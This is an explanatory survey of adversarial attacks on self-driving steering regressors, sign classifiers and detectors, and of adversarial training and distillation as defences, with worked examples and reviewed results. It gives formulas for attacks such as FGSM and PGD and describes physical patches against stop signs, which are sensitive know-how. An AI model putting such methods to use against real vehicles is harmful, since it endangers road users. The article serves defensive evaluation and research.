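# Adversarial training and distillation as defences for driving and perception networks

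## Driving networks, adversarial attacks and the two defences

Self-driving and driver-assistance systems rely on neural networks to turn camera images into outputs the vehicle can act on, such as a steering angle, the position of a pedestrian or the distance to the car ahead. Since 2013 researchers have known that a small, deliberate change to an image can make such a network give a badly wrong output. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Engineers can try to catch it with filters, detectors or extra sensors. They can also change how the network learns. Adversarial training does this by training the network on attacked inputs with the correct answers attached, and distillation does it by training the network on the outputs of another network.

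### The networks and their scores

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides a self-driving system into a sensing layer (cameras, radar, laser scanners), a perception layer that finds objects and distances in the sensor data, and a decision layer that sets speed and steering. Some networks do a single job within this system, while end-to-end networks map a camera image directly to a driving command.

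The simplest end-to-end network is the steering regressor, which outputs a number on a continuous scale, whereas a classifier picks a label. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained one at Nvidia called DAVE-2. It maps the raw pixels of a single front camera to steering commands, and it learned only from a human driver's steering angle. The usual score is root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error across frames. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) scaled the angles to run from −1 to 1. A network that always output 0 would have had an RMSE of 0.207 on their test footage, and their three networks scored between 0.091 and 0.106.

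For attacks, they counted a success whenever the output moved by more than 0.3 from the same network's prediction on the untouched frame. They chose that cut-off, and a higher one would lower the success rates. Because they compared outputs with the network's own prediction rather than the human driver's angle, no attack would succeed against the network that always answers 0. A success rate therefore means little without the clean error. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) also treated steering as classification and reported accuracies of 90% and 86% for its two networks before any attack, which cannot be converted into an RMSE.

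A sign classifier takes an image of a traffic sign and picks one label. Accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly, and an attack succeeds when the label changes. An object detector must draw a box around each object in the frame and name it. Recall is the share of real objects it finds. Mean average precision (mAP) also penalises false alarms. It averages precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, over different levels of recall and then over the object classes. In the common variant mAP50, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used recall and mAP50 to evaluate YOLOv8, a popular detector, on stop signs. For Supercombo, the network inside the driver-assistance software openpilot, it used the error in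 the predicted distance to the car ahead.

Depth estimators output a distance for every pixel of an image. Their error is measured in metres, and the choice of pixels to average matters because an average over the whole image can hide a large error on one car. Planners output the path the car should follow. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacks and retrains two of them, UniAD and VAD, which take images from several cameras. They are scored by the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds.

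All of these scores come from recordings, so a wrong output does not move the car as it would in a closed-loop test. *AdROD* (2026) drove a simulated car towards a stop sign carrying an adversarial patch and sorted the outcomes into a safe stop, a stop on or slightly past the line, and a missed stop. One version of its defence waits for several frames before confirming an attack, which used up braking distance at high speed. A frame-by-frame detection rate would not show this problem. *RACF* (2026), on a physical test vehicle, counted late braking as a failure even if the vehicle eventually stopped. Tests like these are still uncommon. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri found in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that most defences have results only for the perception layer, with no systematic check of the effects on later stages of the driving system.

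### What the attacker may do

An attacker without limits could replace the whole image, so researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The rule for measuring that size is called a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget in L∞ lets every pixel change by up to ε. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The same change can have very different sizes in different norms. In a frame of 1600 by 900 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.2 is a change of 0.2 in L∞, 240 in L2 and 288,000 in L1. Zhang and colleagues used these budgets on their planners, though they swapped the L1 and L2 figures in their text. The value of ε also depends on the pixel scale. Papers use both 0 to 255 and 0 to 1, and ε = 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second.

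Norms work well for describing attacks that spread a faint change over the whole image. They work badly for a sticker or a painted car, because pixels inside the altered area can take any colour and the limit is on the size of that area. In preliminary trials for *RACF*, the share of the stop sign that the patch covered mattered most. Each class of allowed changes is called an attack family.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the output. A black-box attacker has neither, but may be able to send the network inputs and observe the outputs. A black-box attacker can also use a transferred attack, which involves training a substitute network, attacking it, and trying the result on the target.

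An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defence it targets. Such attacks are important for testing because some defences only hide the gradients that attacks follow and leave the adversarial examples in place, a failure known as gradient masking. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks. In one case it cites, Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences.

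A physical attack changes the scene rather than the image file, so it needs no access to the car's computer. But it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so an attack that succeeds digitally may fail in the physical world. Deng and colleagues' survey includes a real-world result in which a specially generated roadside billboard shifted the predictions of steering networks by up to 19 degrees.

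### Computing an attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, θ the network's weights and L the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to find its gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid pixel range to the nearest limit (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

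Suppose a camera has three pixels, and a linear model with weights w = (1, −2, −0.1) classifies its images. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. The image x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.7) shows a stop sign, and the model classifies it correctly with a score of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.07 = 0.13. The loss is 1 minus the score, or zero once the score passes 1, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is −w = (−1, 2, 0.1), with signs (−1, +1, +1). At ε = 0.2, FGSM darkens the first pixel by 0.2 and brightens the other two by 0.2, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.9). The new score is 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.09 = −0.49, and the model no longer outputs "stop sign".

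The score fell by 0.62, which is ε (0.2) times the sum of the weights' absolute values (3.1). That sum grows with the number of pixels. A greyscale frame of 128 by 128 has 16,384 pixels, so if the weights had an average absolute value of 1, an ε of only 0.01 would move the score by about 164. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that many tiny changes add up when they all push the score in the same direction.

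For a linear model like this one, FGSM finds the worst case exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

S is the set of allowed changes, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random change in S and recomputes the gradient at every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This empirical finding applies to small changes to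 every pixel and does not cover patches or painted objects.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that does the most damage for the current weights. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low under these changes. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no allowed change to that image can do much harm. However, PGD only estimates the maximum, so this guarantee can fail if PGD misses a more damaging change.

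In each training step, the program draws a batch of images and starts each at a random point within its budget. It then runs PGD against the current network. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. The program computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and discards the attacked images. It computes fresh attacks for the next batch because the network has changed slightly. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

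In the three-pixel model, the weight update at a learning rate of 0.5 adds half of the attacked image to the weights, which become (1.2, −1.8, 0.35). The attacked image now scores 0.48 − 0.72 + 0.315 = 0.075, and the model outputs "stop sign" again.

Training on random noise does not protect a network as well as training on adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on continually updated FGSM examples. Two control networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on a weak attack is also not enough, even when its examples are recomputed. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples can overfit to them and show no resistance to PGD.

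### Old examples and new ones

Many driving papers use the name adversarial training for a method that takes less computation, which generates a set of adversarial examples once, against the original network, adds them to the training data and retrains. Deng and colleagues did this in their steering experiments. Static adversarial augmentation is a clearer name for this method, which falls outside NIST's definition of adversarial training because the examples are not generated "iteratively during training".

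The three-pixel model can still be fooled after the update, even though it now classifies the stored image (0.4, 0.4, 0.9) correctly. The third weight has gone from −0.1 to 0.35, so a bright third pixel now raises the score. An attacker who reruns FGSM against the new weights with the same budget darkens that pixel instead and gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). This image scores 0.48 − 0.72 + 0.175 = −0.065, so the model misses the stop sign again. Adversarial training would use this new image for its next update, after which the lowest score anywhere within the budget is 0.22. With only three weights, another update on the old image would also fix the problem, but a network with millions of weights leaves the attacker far more directions to try.

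*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compared the two procedures on a logistic regression, a simple classifier rather than a driving network. The static version trained on clean data plus ten PGD copies made against a frozen model. Under fresh attacks at ε = 0.2, its balanced accuracy was 40.4% and the attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time. The model that trained on recomputed attacks had a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, and the attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time. *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) likewise found that retraining a network stopped about 90% of the known adversarial examples, but new ones remained easy to make.

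Testing on old adversarial examples also makes defences that do work look stronger than they are. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 86.0% of seven-step PGD examples made on an ordinary, undefended network. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on examples from an independently trained copy of the defended network, and to 50.0% on examples computed against the network itself. Increasing this last attack to twenty steps lowered accuracy to 45.8%.

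Fixed examples have some value, because an attacker without access to the car's network may have nothing better than a transferred attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) trained networks on examples from static, pre-trained models, which made them much more resistant to attacks transferred from models held out of training. Mądry and colleagues replied that white-box PGD still reliably beats such networks. A good result on stored examples is therefore evidence of resistance to old attacks, and perhaps to transferred ones, but very little evidence of resistance to an attacker who can compute new ones.

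### Distillation, and what to ask of a result

Distillation is used as a defence in two different ways. Defensive distillation trains a new network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, which are graded probabilities instead of hard labels. It aims to make the new network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and it does not require attacked images. Steering regressors have no class probabilities, so Deng and colleagues trained the new network to match the old one's last hidden layer as well as its output. Adversarial distillation is a kind of adversarial training in which the student network sees attacked images and learns to copy a teacher that is already robust.

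For either defence, a reported gain depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Which attacks did the network train on, and did the researchers recompute them as it changed?
2. Which attacks did they test? A network that trained on faint changes to every pixel may have no protection against a patch.
3. Did the attacker adapt, with fresh examples computed against the defended network and, if need be, a method designed to get round the defence?
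4. What happened to clean accuracy, or to clean error for a regressor? Adversarial training usually costs some of it, and a car spends nearly all of its time looking at roads that nobody has tampered with.

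## Why robust training costs clean accuracy and often covers only one kind of attack

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and it protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Researchers have a theory for each limit, but they disagree about how far the first is unavoidable. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, though much of the reasoning also applies to a steering regressor.

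### Weak features that add up

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the data itself can cause the loss of clean accuracy. They built an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature of each input matches the class 95% of the time. Each of the other d features is a noisy number with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the class, so it leans very slightly towards the right class. One of these weak features is almost useless alone, but the noise cancels out when a classifier averages many of them. Once η reaches 3/√d, the average gives the right class more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, an η of 0.03 is enough.

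Training for clean accuracy therefore favours the weak features, since averaging them gives 99% accuracy and the strong feature alone gives 95%. If an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, the mean of each weak feature moves from the right side of zero to the wrong side, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

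Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with these numbers, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) of at most 19%. An attacked input whose strong feature is right and whose weak features all lean towards the wrong class looks exactly like a clean input from that other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of clean data, so a classifier with a clean error of 1% can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It can therefore get at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. Those make up 95% of all attacked inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (On the remaining 5%, all the features point to the wrong class.) At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data would not raise the limit, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

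### The same effect in a steering regressor

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let the steering angle y have a variance of 1. One strong feature, perhaps the position of a lane marking, equals y plus noise of variance 0.25. Another 400 weak features, perhaps faint textures across the frame, each equal 0.2y plus noise of variance 1. The angle and all the noise follow normal distributions. As in the three-pixel model, an attacker who may move every feature of a linear regressor by ε can shift the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here in whichever direction makes the error larger. The worst-case squared error on a frame is then

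$$\left(|e| + \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|\right)^2$$

where e is the error on the clean frame.

Suppose the regressor uses only the weak features. Its best weights are about 0.012 each and add up to 4.7, and its mean squared error on clean frames is 0.059. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can shift the output by 0.47, which raises the average worst-case error to 0.46. If the regressor uses only the strong feature, the best weight is 0.8 and the clean error is 0.20, but the attacker can shift the output by only 0.08, so the worst-case error is 0.26. Of these two predictors, robust training favours the one that uses the strong feature because its worst-case error is lower, even though its clean error is more than three times as large.

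A regressor can also mix the two kinds of feature, which reduces the loss of clean accuracy but does not eliminate it. The best mix for clean frames has a clean error of 0.048 and a worst-case error of 0.35. The best mix under attack lowers the worst-case error to 0.25 but raises the clean error to 0.12.

### TRADES and the price of robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

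$$\mathcal{R}_{rob} = \mathcal{R}_{nat} + \mathcal{R}_{bdy}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that are within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed change can make it get them wrong.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives the example of a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε that are alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs. But every point on the line is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can flip every answer and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the clean inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

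Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. In its common form for several classes it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\right]$$

L penalises wrong answers on clean images. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change between the clean image x and the attacked image x′. The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the designer gives up for stable predictions.

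The robustness gained for each point of clean accuracy lost varies with β. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares and learns how they relate. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell slightly, so raising β beyond 3 reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness.

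### Whether the cost is unavoidable

The examples with strips and artificial features prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the conflict may be weaker or absent in real images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images from different classes are to each other. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair differs by 0.212 in L∞, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. In the other three datasets, the closest pairs were also at least three times the budget apart, once they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

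If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, there is provably a classifier that is perfectly accurate and also robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image changed by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other, so it is still classified correctly.

The two theorems are compatible because the weak features of the two classes overlap in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues built, leaving no gap between the classes for the nearest-class rule to use. The disagreement is over which theorem's assumptions fit photographs. Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the loss of clean accuracy seen in practice. Robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed this difference for TRADES and one other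 method. But applying the nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, and proving that a good classifier exists does not show how to train one.

Measuring distances between existing photographs also leaves out the new images that an attack creates between them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. We shouldn't expect a classifier to keep answering "horse" if an allowed change can make the horse look like something else to a person.

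The separation argument needs restating for steering because angles vary continuously, so two frames that need slightly different angles can look almost the same. Small steering errors may be harmless, so the argument should require only that frames needing very different angles also look very different. Measurements on labelled photographs do not show whether this is true of driving frames.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy when the training set is small, most clearly on handwritten digits, where the attacked images acted as useful extra data. The gain shrank as they added training images and eventually became a loss. A gain in clean accuracy on a small driving dataset is therefore weak evidence that the trade-off has gone away.

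### What the best networks achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. These were some of its CIFAR-10 figures in April 2026, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
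|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Top entry (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES has nine points more robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, but about two points less clean accuracy. The top entry beats both networks on both measures, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million images made by generative models. Wu and colleagues' large vision transformer, also trained mostly on generated images, scored higher still, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and an attack designed for their network might lower the figure. Such an attack lowered the robust accuracy of one RobustBench entry from 75.28% to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the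 top RobustBench entry had only 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

The table understates the loss of clean accuracy, showing a gap of only about one point, because its ordinary network is much smaller than the top entry and had no synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images at the budget used above, 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half of the networks. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points.

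More data and larger networks help, but the returns diminish. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. They calculated that reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

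Robust training is particularly difficult for cars because their computers have to process each frame quickly, which limits the size of the network. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used six training methods to train 60 robust models of each of several architectures. All 60 models got the same 8,979 training images wrong for MobileNet-V2, a compact network, compared with 1,559 for a large WideResNet. A driving network of modest size may therefore not reach the figures reported at the top of a leaderboard.

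Changes to the training method have brought smaller gains. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) added a second teacher network trained only on clean images. The student's clean accuracy rose from 83.25% to 84.08%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.81% to 51.69%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy than the two training methods it builds on. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but engineers still have to measure the loss of clean accuracy on their own task, as researchers have done for sign classifiers and planners.

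### Why protection against one attack can weaken another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that robustness to one type of change can conflict with robustness to another. The invented steering regressor shows how this can happen. So far its attacker has had an L∞ budget. With an L1 budget, the attacker does best by spending all of it on the feature with the largest weight. Take an L1 budget of 1, which is a fortieth of the total change that the L∞ attacker makes. The mean squared errors are:

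| Regressor | Clean | L∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | L1 attack, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 0.059 | 0.46 | 0.064 |
| Strong feature only | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.41 |
| Best mix against L∞ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Best mix against the worse of the two attacks | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Spreading the weights over many features protects the regressor against the L1 attacker but exposes it to the L∞ attacker. Relying on the strong feature does the reverse. Under the L1 attack, the regressor that uses only the strong feature does worse than one that always outputs 0, which would have an error of 1. A sticker resembles the L1 attack in that it concentrates its change in a small part of the image. Training on faint changes to every pixel could therefore push a network towards the features that a sticker can cover.

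The regressor in the last row of the table is a compromise that avoids very large errors under either attack, but other regressors do better against each attack separately. In this example, the compromise has a lower clean error than the best mix against L∞, so covering more attacks does not always lower clean accuracy further.

### Training on several attacks at once

The direct way to balance robustness across several kinds of attack is to run every attack on each training image, then train on either the result with the highest loss or the average loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) instead combines the attacks into one. At each step, its method finds the best move under each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most, so the attack can switch between norms along the way.

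These methods are hard to compare. The same work compared its networks with those of Tramèr and Boneh on CIFAR-10, under L∞ and L1 attacks, but noted that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points. Restarts might have lowered the robust accuracies of Tramèr and Boneh's networks.

Training against several attacks at once takes more computation. With three seven-step attacks, each update needs about 22 forward and backward passes, compared with about eight for a single attack. The network also has to divide its limited capacity among more demands. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that gains against diverse attacks remain limited. It rates new loss functions as only marginally better than plain adversarial training, and considers very large networks and ensembles too computationally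 demanding for practical use. Researchers have also tried mixed-attack training on openpilot's Supercombo network. In every version, the designer has to list the attacks in advance, and an attacker can use one that is not on the list.

### Attacks missing from the training list

Some robustness does carry over to unseen attacks, at least between norms. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images against L∞ attacks. It reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under L∞ attacks. Under L2 and L1 attacks, which were not used in training, it beat the previous best L∞-trained networks by about 14 and 13 points respectively. Greater scale seems to improve robustness to some unseen attacks as well as to the kind used in training, though few carmakers could run a network of that size in a vehicle.

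For smaller networks, the choice of pretrained network to start from matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on L∞ attacks in 1,440 configurations. It measured their accuracy on clean images, on L∞ attacks and on three kinds of change absent from the fine-tuning: L1 attacks, L2 attacks, and common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training, especially in the larger networks. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, often beat newer attention-based designs if they had first trained on a large labelled dataset. This is useful for driving, where small convolutional networks are common. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one network, which resisted unseen corruptions better than the baselines did. This is weaker evidence than a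 test with an unseen attack, because corruptions such as blur and snow are not tailored to the network.

None of these image experiments included a patch, a shadow or a painted object, which differ from the training attacks far more than one norm differs from another. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a larger jump of this kind in text, comparing a spam filter trained on a small selection of attacks with one trained on the full set. On five unseen attacks that insert characters into words, as one of its training attacks did, the first filter was at most 2.3 points behind. The gap was 4.0 points on an attack that reorders the text and 19.8 points on one that swaps letters for look-alike characters from other alphabets. The sizes of these gaps can't be used to predict results for cameras, but the pattern is a reason to test a driving network on each attack family separately.

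## Steering networks under five attacks

A 2020 experiment by Deng and colleagues is the most direct test of both defences on steering networks. They attacked three steering regressors in five ways, then tried to protect each with adversarial training and with distillation. Both defences weakened the mildest attack but did little against most of the others. The reasons are less clear because the five attacks had different budgets and the adversarial training used fixed examples.

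### Three networks and a cut-off

Deng and colleagues trained all three networks on 33,805 road images from Udacity's steering competition and tested them on another 5,614. Epoch, which had done well in the competition, has 33.6 million weights, and Nvidia's DAVE-2 has 6.3 million. VGG16, with 68.2 million, began as an image classifier, and they replaced its last layer with three new ones that output an angle. Each network takes one frame of 128 by 128 pixels and outputs the steering angle as a number between −1 and 1. Their errors on unattacked images would have put them sixth to eighth in the competition. The top three entries worked on video, and the attacks did not apply to them.

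An attack on a classifier has clearly worked if the label changes. A regressor's output moves a little under almost any change to the image, including harmless noise, so researchers have to decide how much movement counts as a successful attack. Deng and colleagues chose 0.3, partly by drawing the car's path on a road image with deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3 the car clearly turned the wrong way. The threshold is reasonable, but a deviation of 0.29 counts as a failed attack, and the threshold stays the same whatever is next to the car.

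*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* avoided the problem in its classification tests, where the label could be left, straight or right. For its regression attack, it divided the squared error after the attack by the squared error before. The median ratio was 2.4, a tenth of the images exceeded 20, and the highest was 69. This ratio can exaggerate the danger because a small change in angle can produce a large ratio when the original error is tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the attack moved the predicted angle by only two degrees, from −4.25 to −2.25. The paper did not test any defences.

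### Five attacks of unequal strength

Deng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had planted malware in the car, where it could alter each frame before the network received it. Their five attacks were:

- The iterative gradient-sign attack (IT-FGSM) takes five gradient-sign steps, with ε set to 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
- The optimisation attack (Opt) looks for a small change that moves the output by 0.3. It adds the L2 size of the change to a penalty for missing that target, and spends up to 100 steps reducing the total.
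- The universal optimisation attack (Opt_uni) runs a similar search over the whole dataset to build a single change that works on most frames.
- AdvGAN trains a second network, called a generator, to produce altered frames that look real and shift the angle. Each pixel may change by up to 0.3.
- Universal AdvGAN trains the generator to produce one change for every frame.

When the attacker had full access to the undefended networks, IT-FGSM succeeded on 59.2% of frames for Epoch, 31.8% for DAVE-2 and 16.2% for VGG16. The other four attacks each succeeded on at least 91% of frames for every network. On one example frame from Deng and colleagues, IT-FGSM moved Epoch's output by 0.07, Opt by 0.31, AdvGAN by 0.41, universal AdvGAN by 0.51 and Opt_uni by 0.72.

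They recommended complex networks where the car's computer can run them, because IT-FGSM succeeded least often against VGG16. The evidence for this is thin. Epoch has five times as many weights as DAVE-2, yet IT-FGSM succeeded against it almost twice as often. Each of the other four attacks also succeeded against VGG16 on more than 95% of frames.

### Retraining on stored attacks

Deng and colleagues used static augmentation for adversarial training. They made five retrained versions of each network, each with stored examples from a different attack. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after retraining on examples of that attack, which should be the easiest case for the defence.

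| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% → 39.3% | 31.8% → 12.0% | 16.2% → 5.8% |
| Opt | 91.2% → 90.3% | 99.3% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 100% |
| Opt_uni | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 98.0% → 99.8% |
| Universal AdvGAN | 99.8% → 99.3% | 96.4% → 89.5% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

Deng and colleagues concluded that retraining helps to some extent against IT-FGSM and Opt. Against Opt, this holds only for DAVE-2, where three of the five retrained versions lowered the success rate by seven to nine points. Epoch barely improved, and VGG16 got worse even after training on Opt's examples. Universal AdvGAN's success rate also fell by a few points against DAVE-2 and VGG16, but an attacker could still misdirect the car on nine frames out of ten, so retraining did not make it meaningfully safer.

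These are probably success rates for new attacks on the retrained networks, although Deng and colleagues do not say so. A network just trained on stored images with the correct angles would be unlikely to get nearly all of them wrong.

Adversarial training worked even when the training examples came from a different attack. DAVE-2 resisted IT-FGSM best after training on Opt_uni examples, which cut the attack's success rate to 11.2%. VGG16 did best after training on AdvGAN examples, at 3.1%. Deng and colleagues argue that a retrained network learns the features of adversarial examples. If so, we would expect IT-FGSM's own examples to give the best protection against IT-FGSM, but they did so only for Epoch. Perhaps training on any set of altered images makes a network slightly less sensitive to small changes. The experiment did not include a network trained on randomly altered frames, which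 would have helped to separate these explanations.

Retraining affected error on clean images differently in each network. DAVE-2's RMSE rose in all five versions, from 0.1055 to between 0.1118 and 0.1162, an increase of 6% to 10%. Four of the five VGG16 versions improved, with the best lowering RMSE from 0.0906 to 0.0788. Epoch improved in three versions and got worse in two. We would expect this if small networks have less capacity to fit attacked images as well as clean ones, and if large networks benefit from the extra data. But three networks are too few to establish that, and Deng and colleagues give only one result per version, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

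### Distillation without a softmax

In a classifier, defensive distillation softens the first network's probabilities with a setting called the temperature. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out, the temperature divides the inputs to the softmax, the final layer that produces the probabilities. A steering regressor has no softmax, so Deng and colleagues matched the last hidden layer instead, where two frames that need the same angle can still produce different values. The new network g learns from the old network f by reducing

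$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lambda\,\lVert z_i - z'_i\rVert + \lVert f(x_i) - g(x_i)\rVert\Big)$$

Here z is the old network's last hidden layer for frame x, and z′ is the new network's. The first term penalises differences between the hidden layers, and the second penalises differences between the angles. λ sets the weight of the hidden-layer term relative to the angle term. Deng and colleagues call λ a temperature, although it does not soften anything, and they tried seven values from 0.01 to 10.

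Researchers had already trained steering networks by matching hidden layers. In *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks*, Hou, Ma and colleagues (2018) trained a steering network to copy features from networks trained on related tasks, such as dividing an image into road, cars and other regions. They wanted better accuracy on sharp curves and in difficult light, not a defence against attacks.

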